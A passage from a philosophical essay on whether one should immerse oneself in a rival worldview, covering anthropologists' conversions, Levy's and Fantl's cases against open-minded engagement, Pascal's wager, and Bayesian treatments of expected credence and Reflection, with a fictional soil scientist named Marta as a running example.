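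A researcher can also participate for a long time without settling whether to believe. Halloy (2016), in *Full participation and ethnographic reflexivity*, draws on the years in which he went from novice to potential initiator in an Afro-Brazilian religion, and from doctoral student to research professor. He defends a position that is neither the religion's own nor that of a detached scientist. Engelke (2002), in *The problem of belief*, looks back on seventeen months with a Zimbabwean church whose prophets drove out evil spirits several times a week. He was unsure how to position himself during these exorcisms, and wondered whether he had to share the belief to understand them.

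All of these people are reporting on themselves, and each had a professional interest in what they reported. Harding recalls being led to think that her credibility depended on resisting any experience of born-again belief. An anthropologist in that position has a reason to understate how far she was drawn in, while a writer who argues for deeper participation has a reason to overstate it.

Nobody appears to have counted how often fieldworkers convert. The closest thing to a list is Timothy Larsen's *The Slain God*, which has biographies of six famous anthropologists. Christianity Today's *Purity and Danger* (2015) notes that the two Victorians, Frazer and Edward Tylor, moved away from Christianity as they went deeper into anthropology. The four from the twentieth century, Evans-Pritchard, Mary Douglas, and Victor and Edith Turner, were Catholics. An OUPblog article suggests that respect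 for other people's religions sometimes led anthropologists to reconsider faith for themselves. It adds that the Turners were committed Marxists when they first went into the field.

Six people chosen for their fame and their interest in religion cannot show how often fieldworkers change their beliefs. A proper count would have to include everyone who did fieldwork, even those whose beliefs did not change and who never wrote about it. It would also have to record changes in any direction. Evans-Pritchard became a Catholic as an adult, after years of work on Zande witchcraft and other African religions, so a count limited to researchers who adopted their hosts' beliefs would record him as unchanged.

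## Why some philosophers advise against open-minded engagement

Anthropologists who bracket a worldview still spend months listening to the reasons people give for it. Some philosophers think that people without the right training should avoid such reasons, or should decide beforehand to give them little weight. These philosophers write mostly about books, articles and lectures, but their advice would also have applied to Marta when the farmers began explaining how the moon draws sap.

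### Levy on laypeople and specialist evidence

Many educated people think they have a duty to look at the evidence on both sides of a controversy. The philosopher Neil Levy argued against this duty in a 2006 paper. He had defended a draft of the paper in the comments on Brian Weatherson's 2004 blog post *Don't be Misled*. One of his examples there was Head Start, an American programme for young children from poor families. In *The Bell Curve*, Richard Herrnstein and Charles Murray used statistics to argue that its benefits are small and disappear as the children grow up. Levy supported Head Start and thought their book was wrong, but said it had taken him a lot of work to be sure.

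Levy asked what someone without the training to check an opposing argument's calculations would gain by reading it. The argument may persuade her to give up a true belief. If it doesn't, her belief is no better supported than before, because she still can't check the calculations. Learning enough to check them could take months or years, and nobody can do that for every subject. Levy concluded that she should rely on experts and, for moral and political controversies, on experts who are also morally wise.

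Millar, in *Epistemic Obligations of the Laity*, also cites psychological evidence that people absorb falsehoods even after a warning. In a 1993 experiment, Gilbert and colleagues gave participants statements about a fictional crime, labelled as true or dubious. Participants who had to do another task while reading tended to judge the criminal more harshly when the dubious statements made the crime sound worse. The result may not apply to someone reading carefully without distraction. But a careful reader who doesn't know much about the subject still has little to check a claim against.

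Millar and Levy disagree about what people should avoid. According to Millar, Levy advised people in 2006 to avoid material that conflicts with what they already believe, so a climate sceptic ought not to read the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Millar advises laypeople to avoid material that contradicts a clear scientific consensus, whatever they believe now. His rule is safer because it doesn't keep people from evidence against a mistaken belief just because they already hold it, but it applies only to questions on which scientists overwhelmingly agree.

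In *Do your own research!*, Levy (2022) observes that people who reject official accounts have often done more research than those who accept them. Some online groups that opposed mask rules during the Covid pandemic ran tutorials on analysing raw infection figures. Levy thinks such research leads many people to false conclusions. He also thinks expertise is narrower than most people suppose. A historian who knows the farms and markets of Renaissance Italy, for example, may be unable to judge a dispute about intellectual life in its cities.

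He does want laypeople to find out whom to believe by consulting reliable sources written for non-experts, which he calls shallow research. Someone troubled by David Irving's denial of the Holocaust can read the Wikipedia article on Irving and a book for general readers by the historian Richard Evans instead of searching the archives in Berlin.

Marta was a layperson about only some of the farmers' claims. As a soil scientist, she could judge a trial of crop yields, and Levy does not object to experts examining evidence in their own field. But she was much less able to judge an argument that drew on astronomy.

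### Exploratory inquiry

Levy would not want people to stop studying views they reject. He thinks research can lead someone to lose knowledge but still increase their understanding, which is the ability to explain why something happened and what would have happened in other circumstances. He imagines a woman who investigates the collapse of the World Trade Center and ends up believing that officials were complicit in the attack. She has lost knowledge of some basic facts, but she may be able to explain better than most people how the official account fits together, including why hijackers would have chosen those flights.

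Levy's remedy is exploratory inquiry, which means studying a view to understand it while giving one's own findings little weight against what the experts say. He compares it to a school experiment on Hooke's law, the principle that a spring stretches in proportion to the load on it. A pupil whose measurements don't fit the law concludes that she made a mistake and keeps believing the law. Someone reading a book by a climate sceptic should likewise expect arguments that she can't answer. Levy compares her to someone looking through a book of visual illusions, who expects things to look different from how they are.

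Levy's explorer keeps her original belief at nearly full strength, whereas bracketing would require her to suspend judgment. She may also let contrary findings add up, unlike Joost, who would have ignored any field trial. In Levy's view, if many different attempts to confirm the official view fail, she should begin to worry and consult people with other skills and biases. He admits that he cannot say how many failures are enough, and that a person may come to trust her own findings too much without noticing.

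Levy adds in a footnote that this method may suit texts better than people. Civility and sociability make it hard to keep discounting what a sincere person says. The method therefore works best for someone who reads about the lunar calendar at home. Marta would have had to discount the farmers' reasons at supper every evening, and even while she presented them on open days.

### Convinced by each ancient history in turn

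The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander came to similar advice through his own reading. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, an essay he reposted in 2019, he describes reading *Ages in Chaos*, Immanuel Velikovsky's unorthodox history of the ancient world, when he was young. The book seemed obviously correct until he read the rebuttals, which seemed so devastating that he felt foolish for having believed Velikovsky. The replies to the rebuttals convinced him again, and he kept changing his mind through several more rounds.

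Alexander escaped by reading other unorthodox historians. They variously explained Noah's flood as a memory of the fall of Atlantis, of a change in the earth's orbit, of a lost Ice Age civilisation, or of waves from a meteor strike. Each case seemed practically proven, but they contradicted one another. He concluded that he was gullible about ancient history and could not judge whether an argument in that field was true by how convincing he found it. He decided to believe the professors of archaeology and ignore arguments against them, however good they sounded.

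His method has an advantage over Levy's because he discovered that his judgment was unreliable without first knowing which historian was right. Marta could have run a similar test by spending another six months with growers whose calendar contradicted the first. If she had come home half convinced of that calendar too, she would have had good reason to distrust both changes of mind.

But the discovery didn't show that the professors were right, so Alexander needed a separate reason to trust them. The essay offers little beyond their prestige. He recognises that the habit protects whatever is already familiar, and notes that in some circles it sounds odd to say astrology doesn't work. He also thinks society needs some people who lack the habit. They are more likely to become terrorists or followers of Velikovsky, but only they can discover that something everyone takes for granted is wrong.

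### Fantl on arguments with no visible flaw

Levy and Alexander advise people to rely on experts. Fantl's argument in *The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2018) starts from what a person already knows. He says someone is open-minded towards an argument only if she is willing to become significantly less sure of her own view after spending time on the argument, finding each step compelling and failing to find a flaw. Fantl thinks she should often be unwilling to become less sure in these circumstances.

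Trick proofs in arithmetic are the easiest examples of arguments that a person can reasonably reject without finding the mistake. Let *a* and *b* be equal numbers other than zero. Then *a*² = *ab*, and subtracting *b*² from both sides gives *a*² − *b*² = *ab* − *b*². Factoring gives (*a* + *b*)(*a* − *b*) = *b*(*a* − *b*), and dividing both sides by (*a* − *b*) leaves *a* + *b* = *b*. Since *a* equals *b*, 2*b* = *b*, so 2 = 1 and therefore 1 = 0. The mistake is the division, because *a* − *b* is zero. A pupil who can't find the mistake still knows that 1 is not 0, and it would be unreasonable for her to become less sure of it.

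Fantl argues that the same can happen with disputed questions in politics, religion and science. He borrows a point from the philosopher Tom Kelly, who noted that when someone can't find a flaw in an argument, either the argument has no flaw or she can't see it. Clever people often produce misleading arguments, so if her own view is well supported, the better explanation may be that she missed a flaw. Refusing to change her mind can then be a kind of modesty about her abilities.

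Fantl (2024), in *Précis of The Limitations of the Open Mind*, sets out the main argument in three steps:

1. A person can know that a controversial claim is true even though she has met an argument against it in which she can find no flaw.
2. When she knows something, she should do whatever it gives her a decisive reason to do. If she knows that a glass contains petrol, she normally should not drink from it.
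3. The fact that an argument is misleading is normally a decisive reason not to become more confident of its conclusion.

It follows that someone who knows a conclusion is false, and so knows that the argument for it is misleading, should disregard the argument. Fantl acknowledges that this comes close to a paradox, associated with Gilbert Harman and Saul Kripke, in which knowing something seems to entitle a person to ignore all evidence against it. He accepts that it sometimes does. But he also thinks that some counterarguments destroy a person's knowledge, and she can then no longer use it to dismiss them. Most of the dispute is therefore about the first step.

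### Whether amateurs are safer than experts

Fantl claims that ignorance of a subject can help a person keep her knowledge. Suppose that a misleading statistical argument would fool an amateur nineteen times in twenty but an expert only once in twenty, and that a sound argument would convince either of them almost every time. An amateur who finds no flaw in an argument has learned very little, because she would probably have found none even if it were misleading, whereas an expert who finds none has much more reason to reconsider. Fantl adds that this holds only if the amateur's own belief rests on something she is competent to judge.

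He applies this to people who reject psychic powers but can't find a flaw in the statistical studies that seem to show that they exist. In his view, it can be obvious to these people that there are no psychic powers, and this sense of obviousness can amount to knowledge.

Ballantyne (2024), in *Let Me Think About It More*, agrees that people can sometimes dismiss arguments they can't fault. For example, a reader can dismiss an article by industry-funded scientists who deny that smoking causes cancer. But Ballantyne thinks she can do so because she knows about the medical consensus and the scientists' likely bias. An amateur's sense of what is obvious about a specialised subject wasn't formed by a representative sample of the evidence, so it can be right only by luck. He adds that a thoughtful amateur should be uneasy about being excused from changing her mind only because she never did the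 work of becoming an expert.

Fantl replies that an amateur can reasonably expect an argument she doesn't understand to look worrying, and can presume that an expert would find the flaw. He concedes that she may lose her knowledge if she learns that an expert tried to find the flaw and failed. He also points out that laypeople know many things outside their expertise, such as that chlorophyll makes plants green.

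The chlorophyll example seems to support Ballantyne, since most people know about chlorophyll from teachers and books, which passed on what scientists had found. Fantl is right that an amateur has little reason to change her mind because of an argument she can't assess. But this doesn't show that her original belief was a good one. Marta's farmers could have dismissed her plot trial in the same way. They know little about statistics, so they would expect to find no fault in her figures even if there were one. But they have watched fields for forty years and feel competent to judge them. Fantl can answer that the farmers don't know the calendar works, but they would say they do.

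### Talking with a closed mind

A person who should not listen with an open mind might still listen with a closed one. Fantl thinks this can be appropriate when, for example, she wants to understand the other person better, but that it often goes wrong when she wants to change someone's mind. She deceives the other person if she hides that she has already decided, but if she admits it, she will probably seem condescending and persuade nobody. Fantl objects to such deception by the Listening Project, an organisation that tries to change attitudes on subjects such as race by asking people sympathetic questions.

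McCormick thinks he exaggerates the difficulty. She imagines a friend who loses a job, spends months at home on social media and begins to repeat the claims of QAnon, a conspiracy theory about Satan-worshipping paedophiles in power. McCormick would try to understand what had drawn her friend to these ideas, but would be unwilling to adopt them. She compares this to helping someone with an irrational fear, where a helper can leave things unsaid without deceiving anyone. She also thinks it quite possible that the friend could share her aim on learning of it, if the aim is to help the friend regain autonomy.

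Fantl agrees that such conversations can succeed without deception, but thinks they take unusual charm. The friend wanted to discuss the evidence point by point, not to receive counselling. Fantl also thinks that what McCormick leaves unsaid matters, because the friend might reasonably refuse to talk to someone who was unwilling to learn from the conversation. He compares her to an estate agent who conceals from a buyer that the sellers are avowed Nazis.

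This objection is weaker against someone who enters a worldview only to understand it, because she has less to hide. Marta could have told the farmers on her first day that she thought the calendar was superstition and wanted to know why they used it. Some might have sent her away, but practitioners of the possession religion in Belém admitted Emma Cohen to their healing rituals even though she did not share their beliefs.

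### When there is no knowledge or consensus to rely on

All this advice depends on already having something trustworthy to rely on. Readers of Weatherson's post raised this problem with Levy in 2004. Neel Krishnaswami asked how anyone could rationally believe her position if she couldn't evaluate the evidence for or against it. Sebastian Holsclaw objected that someone who already trusted the wrong experts would have no way to correct the mistake.

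Levy answers Krishnaswami well by pointing out that people know a great deal because others have told them, and would know very little if they could rely only on what they had checked. A layperson can therefore know that vaccines are safe without being able to assess a clinical trial.

Holsclaw's objection is harder to answer, and Levy largely concedes it in 2022. Soviet scientific institutions promoted Trofim Lysenko's false theories for political reasons, with disastrous results for agriculture, and a Soviet citizen who followed Levy's advice would have believed them. Levy replies that people should defer to self-described authorities only when the other institutions of civil society accept them as authorities. He admits that this begs the question against anyone who doubts those institutions, and that no fully independent check exists. He falls back on the claim that laypeople who judge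 for themselves rarely do better than even an unreliable authority. That is plausible when the subject is the genetics of a virus, but less so when a farmer can see that a recommended method is ruining his crop.

The two sides in a dispute between worldviews often disagree about who the experts are. Levy's rule would have worked well for Marta, since agricultural scientists study what makes crops grow and her society generally accepts their authority. It would have helped Ewing less when she wondered whether a saint had visited her dream. Under the rule, it seems that whether a layperson should believe in such visits depends on whether respected institutions where she lives vouch for saints. She would also find no consensus to defer to among philosophers or theologians on whether God exists.

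Levy can reply that a lack of trustworthy experts doesn't make laypeople any better at weighing evidence. He says something similar about political and economic forecasting, where Philip Tetlock found that experts were no more reliable than non-experts. Levy accepts that people can learn to distrust experts in some fields, though he thinks they would probably still do no worse by deferring to them. But if nobody is reliable on a question, a person also has little reason to trust the view she started with. Exploratory inquiry works only if she has good grounds for giving one side much more weight than the other.

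Fantl answers that his principle applies only to people who actually know. He compares it to the rule that a gun is safe to fire if it is empty, which is true even though a person who wrongly thinks the gun is empty may kill someone by following it. He admits that his book says little about how to tell when one knows something. He claims only that a critic can't grant that someone knows an argument is misleading and then complain that she won't consider it, so the critic has to show that she doesn't know.

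This is a fair point about how to argue with closed-minded people, but it doesn't much help someone deciding whether to enter a rival worldview. As Ballantyne notes, when a topic is controversial, people often also dispute whether anyone knows the answer, and they can't always tell knowing from merely thinking they know. When Everett first went to the Amazon, he would presumably have said he knew Christianity was true. If he had applied Fantl's principle on that basis, he would have disregarded the Pirahã's question about whether anyone had seen Jesus. Disregarding it would have saved him from a mistake if he did know, but if Christianity was false, he would have stayed mistaken.

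The risks of listening also depend on how well a person judges what she hears. Duijf argues that open-mindedness is valuable in many circumstances if people are even mildly competent at evaluating their sources and their sources' claims. Levy doubts that laypeople are competent enough on specialist questions, but the same person may judge crop trials well and ancient history poorly. Reading several persuasive authors who contradict one another, as Alexander did, is an easy way for a person to test her judgment on a subject before immersing herself in one author's worldview.

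## Pascal's advice to act as if one believes

Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century French mathematician, told some unbelievers to behave like Catholics so that they would become Catholics. His advice is nearly the opposite of that of Levy and Fantl, who want people to protect what they already know. Someone who follows Pascal enters a worldview hoping that it will convert him, whereas Marta went to the farm to understand the growers and came home half convinced by accident.

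The advice comes at the end of the argument known as Pascal's wager. In *Pensées*, Pascal holds that reason cannot settle whether God exists, and compares the question to a coin toss. He thinks everyone has to bet one way or the other. Someone who bets on God gains an eternity of happiness if right and gives up only some worldly pleasures if wrong. Even a small chance of an infinite reward is worth more than any finite reward, so Pascal concludes that a sensible person bets on God. Critics object that the same reasoning would favour any religion that promised an infinite reward.

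Pascal then imagines an unbeliever who accepts all this but describes himself as "so made that I cannot believe". Pascal tells him that his passions are the obstacle and that more proofs of God won't remove it. He advises the man to copy people who were once in his position and began by acting as if they believed, taking holy water and having masses said. The advice is therefore for someone who wants to believe but can't, not for a contented atheist.

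Some people want to believe in God but don't. In *Pascal on Self-Caused Belief*, the philosopher Stephen Davis remembers a student he calls Peter, a minister's son who envied his parents' faith and asked how to make himself believe. They had long conversations about it, but as far as Davis knew, Peter remained a sceptic.

Readers disagree about what Pascal thought the holy water would do. In W. F. Trotter's translation, it will make you believe and "deaden your acuteness". The French verb is *abêtir*, from *bête*, a beast, and it ordinarily means to make someone stupid. Warman and Efird's *After Pascal's Wager* quotes a milder translation, "make you more docile". Other readers think Pascal meant habit. He thought that people are partly automatons and that custom trains this part of them. He also wrote several times of "the machine", which, according to an Early Modern Texts glossary, is usually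 a coded reference to the wager, with a suggestion of mechanical thinking. On this reading, the unbeliever's reason has already accepted the bet, and the holy water trains the rest of him to follow it.

Reading Pascal's advice as being about habit makes his intentions look better, but it doesn't give the new belief more support. If rituals train people equally well whether or not God exists, the change in belief they produce is unwarranted. The unbeliever in the dialogue seems to notice the danger, since he answers that this is just what he is afraid of. Pascal asks what he has to lose, though earlier in the argument Pascal himself said that a person has two things to lose, the true and the good.

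### Control over belief

Pascal recommends holy water because he doesn't think people can simply decide to believe. The philosopher William Alston asked readers to imagine being offered $500 million to believe that the United States is still a British colony. Most people would like the money but still couldn't believe it. People do have some influence over what they believe, though, and *A Permissivist Defense of Pascal's Wager* (Elizabeth Jackson, 2021) distinguishes four kinds.

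| Kind of control | Everyday example | What it would mean for belief in God |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Raising a hand | Believing at once, in response to the wager |
| Semi-direct | Preparing dinner | Believing after a short period of deliberation or of dwelling on favourable evidence |
| Long-range | Lowering one's blood pressure | Attending church for months or years with the aim of believing |
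| Indirect influence | Becoming more critical of gossip | Spending more time on religious claims without aiming at any particular belief |

Pascal's regimen is an attempt at long-range control. Davis thinks it probably works when four conditions hold: reason can't settle the question, the person strongly wants to believe, she understands that believing is in her interest, and she acts as if she believed. The first condition excludes absurd cases. Nobody could earn a million dollars by coming to believe that a twenty-foot rhinoceros is hiding in the college gymnasium, because anyone can check.

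Davis adds that the unbeliever could spend time with believers, commit himself in public, read great theologians, talk with intelligent defenders of the faith, and never question or criticise its central claims. Reading and talking might lead him to a good argument, but never questioning the central claims would protect a false religion as well as a true one. It would also protect non-religious beliefs, such as planting crops by the moon.

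The philosopher J. L. Mackie accepted that people can bring themselves to believe in this way, but objected to it as "playing tricks on oneself". Davis replies that Pascal's advice covers only questions that reason can't decide, so nobody who follows it believes against the evidence. He also argues that the choice is forced, since a person who suspends judgement goes without the belief and its benefits just as an atheist does. This is a fair reason to decide how to live before the evidence is complete, but not a reason to become more confident, because a person can attend Mass every week while still thinking God's existence only 50% likely.

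### Regimens for other faiths

Warman and Efird explain how a regimen could produce belief without new evidence. Their example is Sally, who finds the evidence about God inconclusive and joins a religious community for Pascal's reasons. They suggest that she gradually adopts the community's standards of evidence, which are lower than hers on this question.

They compare Sally to a man named Ainsley, who wrongly thinks that his colleague Hector is allergic to peanuts. Ainsley looks at the cookies in a café and won't believe that they are peanut-free. When Hector explains that he has no allergy, Ainsley believes the cookies are peanut-free on the same evidence, because a mistake would no longer matter. Before Sally joined, she would have been mortified to be wrong about God, and she worried about growing apart from her family. Her new friends already believe, so she has less to fear from a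 mistake and needs less evidence to believe.

The philosopher Daniel Garber raised two difficulties for beliefs that people acquire by acting as if they already believed. First, going to Mass is not a process of study, so the resulting belief resembles one that somebody gets from a pill. Second, other regimens would have produced different beliefs. A person who studied the Talmud and kept kosher would become an Orthodox Jew, one who prayed in a mosque and visited Mecca would become a Muslim, and one who joined a coven would come to believe in magic.

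Warman and Efird answer that practice may have changed Sally's standards, but she now believes what those standards and her evidence support, so her case is not like taking a pill. Like Vavova, they deny that a belief is irrational just because chance played a part in it. Their example is someone who would not believe that the Secret Ballot Act passed in 1872 if she had never taken a course on British parliamentary history.

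The history course is a poor comparison for the regimen, though. The course would have taught 1873 if Parliament had passed the Act that year, whereas the regimen produces Catholics, Muslims or witches depending on who runs it. Warman and Efird claim only that beliefs of this kind are sometimes rational, and Sally may well be doing nothing wrong by her new standards. But those standards would have dropped just as far if God did not exist, so her change of belief is still unwarranted. Paul's sceptic feared this kind of change when he declined to join in worship.

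### James's objection and Jackson's defence

In *The Will to Believe* (1896), the American philosopher William James defended religious faith but criticized Pascal's advice. He argued that masses and holy water could tempt only people who already had some tendency to believe in them, and to Protestants like his audience they seemed out of the question. He also thought that a faith adopted by calculation would lack the inner life of real faith, and that God might take particular pleasure in denying such believers their reward.

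James was probably right that few people would start such a regimen for a religion they found absurd. But his objection is weaker once they are immersed in it, because exposure may make a view they had dismissed feel possible. Harding had no intention of becoming a Baptist, but after one long afternoon with a pastor she caught herself asking what God was trying to tell her.

James argued that people may sometimes believe without sufficient evidence. He was answering the English mathematician W. K. Clifford, who held that this is always wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pragmatic Arguments and Belief in God*, James allowed such belief only when the evidence leaves the question open, both answers are real possibilities for the person, she cannot avoid choosing, and something important depends on the choice.

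One of James's reasons bears on immersion. He thought some evidence might be available only to people who believe first, just as someone who waits for proof of friendship before being friendly will make few friends. If so, a person who follows Clifford's rule will never find some truths, however carefully she looks. But belief also makes people see signs that aren't there. A new believer who feels that God has answered her prayers has to ask how likely she would be to feel this if her belief were false.

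Jackson's defence of Pascal starts from a similar thought about open questions. She relies on permissivism, the view that the same evidence can rationally permit more than one attitude to a claim. The philosopher Blake Roeber imagines walking across a meadow towards a brownish object in a tree, which his daughter says is a bird and his son says is a plastic bag. He ought to suspend judgement while the object is far off, and to believe it was a bird once it flies away. Somewhere in between, according to Roeber, his evidence permits him to believe it is a bird but does not require him to.

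Jackson thinks many people are in this position about God. People have argued both sides for centuries, and informed people disagree. She cites a survey in which about 70% of professional philosophers were atheists and 15% theists, while about 70% of philosophers of religion were theists. She argues that someone whose evidence permits both belief and agnosticism can often choose between them, perhaps by focusing on part of the evidence. The philosopher Peter van Inwagen, for instance, recalled a period before his conversion when he could switch at will between seeing the universe as needing no explanation and seeing it as dependent on something else.

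Jackson sees no reason why a belief that the evidence already permits should become irrational because someone chose it for its benefits. Picking an attitude at random would be no better. She doesn't try to prove permissivism in the paper, and philosophers such as Roger White reject it. The survey gives it only modest support, since people who believe in God may be more likely to go into the philosophy of religion. Two groups can also disagree even if neither group's evidence permits both answers.

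Even if Jackson is right, her conclusion supports immersion less than it may seem to. She defends a choice between believing, disbelieving and suspending judgement, without relying on a choice between credences. Someone whose evidence supports a credence of 0.5 might be allowed to call herself a believer, but her choice gives her no reason to raise that credence. She would also have made the same choice, in hope of the same reward, if God did not exist. A belief can therefore be rational in Jackson's sense even if the change that led to it was unwarranted.

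Jackson limits her defence to views that the evidence leaves open. Marta could not have used it when she arrived at the farm, because her evidence then supported a credence of about 0.02 in the lunar calendar.

Choosing a belief by concentrating on favourable evidence is also risky. Clifford described a shipowner who doubted whether his old ship was fit to sail, but reassured himself by recalling the voyages and storms she had survived. He watched her leave, untroubled, and she sank. Jackson replies that the same technique can be harmless, as when someone has formed a bad impression of a new colleague on thin evidence and deliberately looks for signs of kindness. But that person is correcting a judgement that went beyond the evidence, whereas the shipowner suppressed a doubt that the evidence supported.

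### Whether a rational person can expect to be persuaded

Pascal's unbeliever predicts that he will become more confident that God exists. If he expects to have good reasons for that confidence later, it is puzzling that he isn't more confident already. Probability theory makes the puzzle precise.

Let *H* be a claim and *E* something that a person might observe. If *H* is true, it is true either together with *E* or without it, so

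P(*H*) = P(*H* and *E*) + P(*H* and not-*E*).

The probability of *H* and *E* together is the probability of *E* multiplied by the probability of *H* given *E*, which mathematicians write as P(*H* | *E*). The same holds for not-*E*, so

P(*H*) = P(*E*) × P(*H* | *E*) + P(not-*E*) × P(*H* | not-*E*).

A person who responds rationally to evidence will have the credence P(*H* | *E*) if she observes *E*, and P(*H* | not-*E*) if she doesn't. The right-hand side is therefore the average of her possible future credences, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. This average is her expected future credence, and it equals her current credence.

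Marta's plot trial is an example. She began with a credence of 0.02 that lunar sowing raises yields. The trial had a 0.8 probability of showing a clear difference if lunar sowing raises yields and a 0.05 probability if it doesn't, so the overall probability of a clear difference was 0.02 × 0.8 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.065. A clear difference would have raised her credence to about 0.25, and no clear difference would have lowered it to about 0.004. The average of these, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.065 × 0.25 + 0.935 × 0.004, which is 0.02 apart from rounding. She could expect to learn something from the trial without expecting it to raise or lower her credence on average.

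According to *The Principle of Redundant Reflection* (2025), a person who finds a reason to change her credence just by thinking about data she might see must have started with a faulty or incomplete model. In *The Externalist's Guide to Fishing for Compliments*, Salow argues that people who would like to believe something, such as that they are popular, can't deliberately set up an inquiry that they expect to produce mainly evidence for it.

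An unbeliever can decide to read only books by believers, but if he keeps in mind how he chose them, he will expect to find good arguments in them. Each good argument should then raise his credence only a little, and a weak argument from the best available defender should lower it. The reading list will push him towards belief only if he forgets to allow for how he selected it.

The rule is harder to apply when people are unsure what their evidence is. A convert may not know, for example, whether she felt a presence during prayer or only wished to feel one. If people in this position updated by the standard method, they could design experiments that were sure to raise their credence in a claim whether or not it was true. *Updating for Externalists* denies that this would be rational inquiry and proposes a different method of updating for them.

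### Reflection and its exceptions

Bas van Fraassen, whose distinction between accepting and believing a theory would have been of limited help to Marta, turned this reasoning into a principle about trusting one's future self. He called it Reflection. If Cr₀ stands for a person's credences now and Cr₁ for her credences at a later time, Reflection requires that

Cr₀(*A* | Cr₁(*A*) = *r*) = *r*.

A person's credence in a claim *A*, on the supposition that she will later have credence *r* in it, should be *r*. Someone who is certain that she will be 90% confident of rain tomorrow should be 90% confident already. If she is unsure what she will think, her credence now should be the average of the credences she might later have, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is.

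Van Fraassen (1995), in *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens*, defends a weaker version that applies even to people with imprecise credences. It requires only that a person's present opinion lie within the range of opinions she thinks she may come to hold. He imagines a weather forecaster who, at six in the evening, announces a 50% chance of rain. The next morning's forecast will be below 20% on every set of overnight data that his manual allows for. The forecaster's method is plainly defective, since he could have given a lower figure at six.

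Reflection has a standard exception. David Christensen imagined a drug called LSQ that makes people 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. Someone who knows she is about to take it knows what she will believe, but she would be foolish to believe it now. Spohn (2023) calls it well known that Reflection holds only under restrictions.

Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, states the restriction exactly. A person must follow Reflection if she is certain that her future evidence will be true and that she will respond to it in the way that she now regards as rational. The taker of LSQ expects to fail this test. When a person only suspects that she will fail it, Briggs has her subtract a correction, so that

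Cr₀(*A* | Cr₁(*A*) = *r*) = *r* − *D*,

where *D* is the amount by which she expects *r* to exceed what her evidence will support. If she thinks she may come to have a credence of 0.9 on evidence that supports only 0.6, then *D* is 0.3 and she should treat her future 0.9 as a reason for 0.6.

Briggs applies this to a magician named Persi. A person is 90% certain that Persi knows how a coin landed, and she knows he is eloquent enough to convince her completely either way. If he says heads, there is a 90% chance that he knows and a 5% chance that he has guessed correctly, so she should treat her future certainty as a reason for a credence of 0.95 in heads. She should give no weight to a future conviction that she can fly if it comes from LSQ, because the drug produces that conviction whether or not she can fly.

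Another of Briggs's examples closely resembles immersion. An agnostic is deciding whether to enrol at "William James University", where every professor thinks that people may choose what to believe. She expects that spending her time among them would probably make her a theist. If she thinks the university would ruin her standards, she should treat it as she would LSQ. If she thinks it would teach her to notice a kind of evidence she has been bad at gathering, she should trust the person she will become, and raise her credence now to the extent that she expects to become a theist. If she thinks it would do some of both, her case resembles Persi's.

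Briggs's analysis shows what the applicant has to decide, but it doesn't settle which description of the university is correct. Like Paul's sceptic, she has to judge that by standards she expects will change.

### Pruss on the threshold for belief

In *Epistemic rationality and Pascal's Wager*, the philosopher Alexander Pruss (2026) uses the rule about expected credence to pose a dilemma for Pascal. Someone who goes to Mass in order to believe expects this to work either by giving her evidence or in some other way.

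Suppose she expects to find evidence for God's existence at Mass. If this expectation isn't rational, she has no good reason to go. If it is rational, she already has evidence that there are facts in favour of God's existence, so she should raise her credence now and doesn't need Mass. If she instead expects Mass to work by habit or emotion, she is setting out to give herself a belief by non-rational means, which Pruss thinks people should not do.

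Pruss mentions that people can rationally expect to become more confident in a belief by making it true. A person who takes up running can expect to become more confident that she won't die of heart disease, because running lowers her risk and she will notice that she is fitter. Nobody can make God's existence more likely by going to church, so Pascal's unbeliever can't use this method.

Pruss used to find the worry about self-deception impressive, but he now thinks the part of the dilemma about evidence contains a mistake. People can't rationally expect their credence to rise on average, but they can rationally expect to become more likely to believe. To show this, he uses a simple model in which a person believes something if and only if her credence is above a threshold, such as 0.9.

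His example is a coin that somebody else has tossed out of sight. The observer has a credence of 0.5 that the coin is fair and 0.5 that it has heads on both sides, so she doesn't believe that it is fair. If she looks, she will see tails with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 1/4. Only a fair coin can show tails, so her credence that it is fair will then be 1. She will see heads with probability 3/4. Of this, 1/4 comes from the fair coin and 1/2 from the double-headed one, so her credence that the coin is fair will fall to 1/3. The average is

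1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/2,

exactly where she began. But if she doesn't look, she has no chance of coming to believe that the coin is fair, and if she does look, she has one chance in four. Seeing heads costs her nothing in this respect, since she didn't believe it before either. There is nothing irrational about looking.

Pruss then returns to the example of going to Mass. Suppose an agnostic has a credence of 0.5 in God and thinks that, if God exists, going to Mass has a 20% chance of transforming her life in an obvious and radical way. If such a transformation would raise her credence above the threshold, she is more likely to end up a believer if she goes than if she stays at home, and she can go for that reason without deceiving herself.

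For this to work, the transformation must also be rare among churchgoers if God doesn't exist. With a prior of 0.5 and a threshold of 0.9, it has to be more than nine times as likely if God exists, so its probability if he doesn't must be below about 2.2%. At 1%, a transformed churchgoer would reach a credence of about 0.95. At 5%, she would reach only 0.8 and would not count as a believer. Since joining any close community changes some people's lives, a figure as low as 1% needs defending.

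The agnostic must also be prepared to lower her credence in God if no transformation comes. If the probability of a transformation is 20% if God exists and 1% if not, her credence should fall from 0.5 to about 0.45. Nothing that happened under Pascal's regimen would count against God like this. Pascal told the unbeliever not to look for more proofs, so Pruss is probably right to doubt that Pascal had anything like this in mind. Pruss says his own argument does not defend using rituals for their non-rational effects.

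The same arithmetic can give believers a reason to avoid evidence. Suppose one of Marta's farmers has a credence of 0.92 that the calendar works. If he lets her run the plot trial, there is a 26% chance that it will show no clear difference and lower his credence to about 0.71, below the threshold. On average, he expects no change in his credence, but since he already believes, the trial can only preserve his belief or end it. If he values being a believer, he may prefer not to let her run it.

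### One's own conversion as evidence

Someone who has already converted can use the same mathematics to work out how strongly her conversion supports her new belief. She needs a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable an observation is if a claim is true than if it is false. Here the observation is that she lived among believers and came to agree with them.

Suppose she began with a credence of 10% in the view. Immersion converts 60% of people like her if the view is true and 50% if it is false. The probability that the view is true and she converts is 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. The probability that it is false and she converts is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Given that she has converted, the probability that the view is true is

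0.06 / (0.06 + 0.45) = 0.118,

or 11.8%. If immersion would convert only 10% of people when the view is false, the second figure falls to 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the result is 0.06 / 0.15, or 40%.

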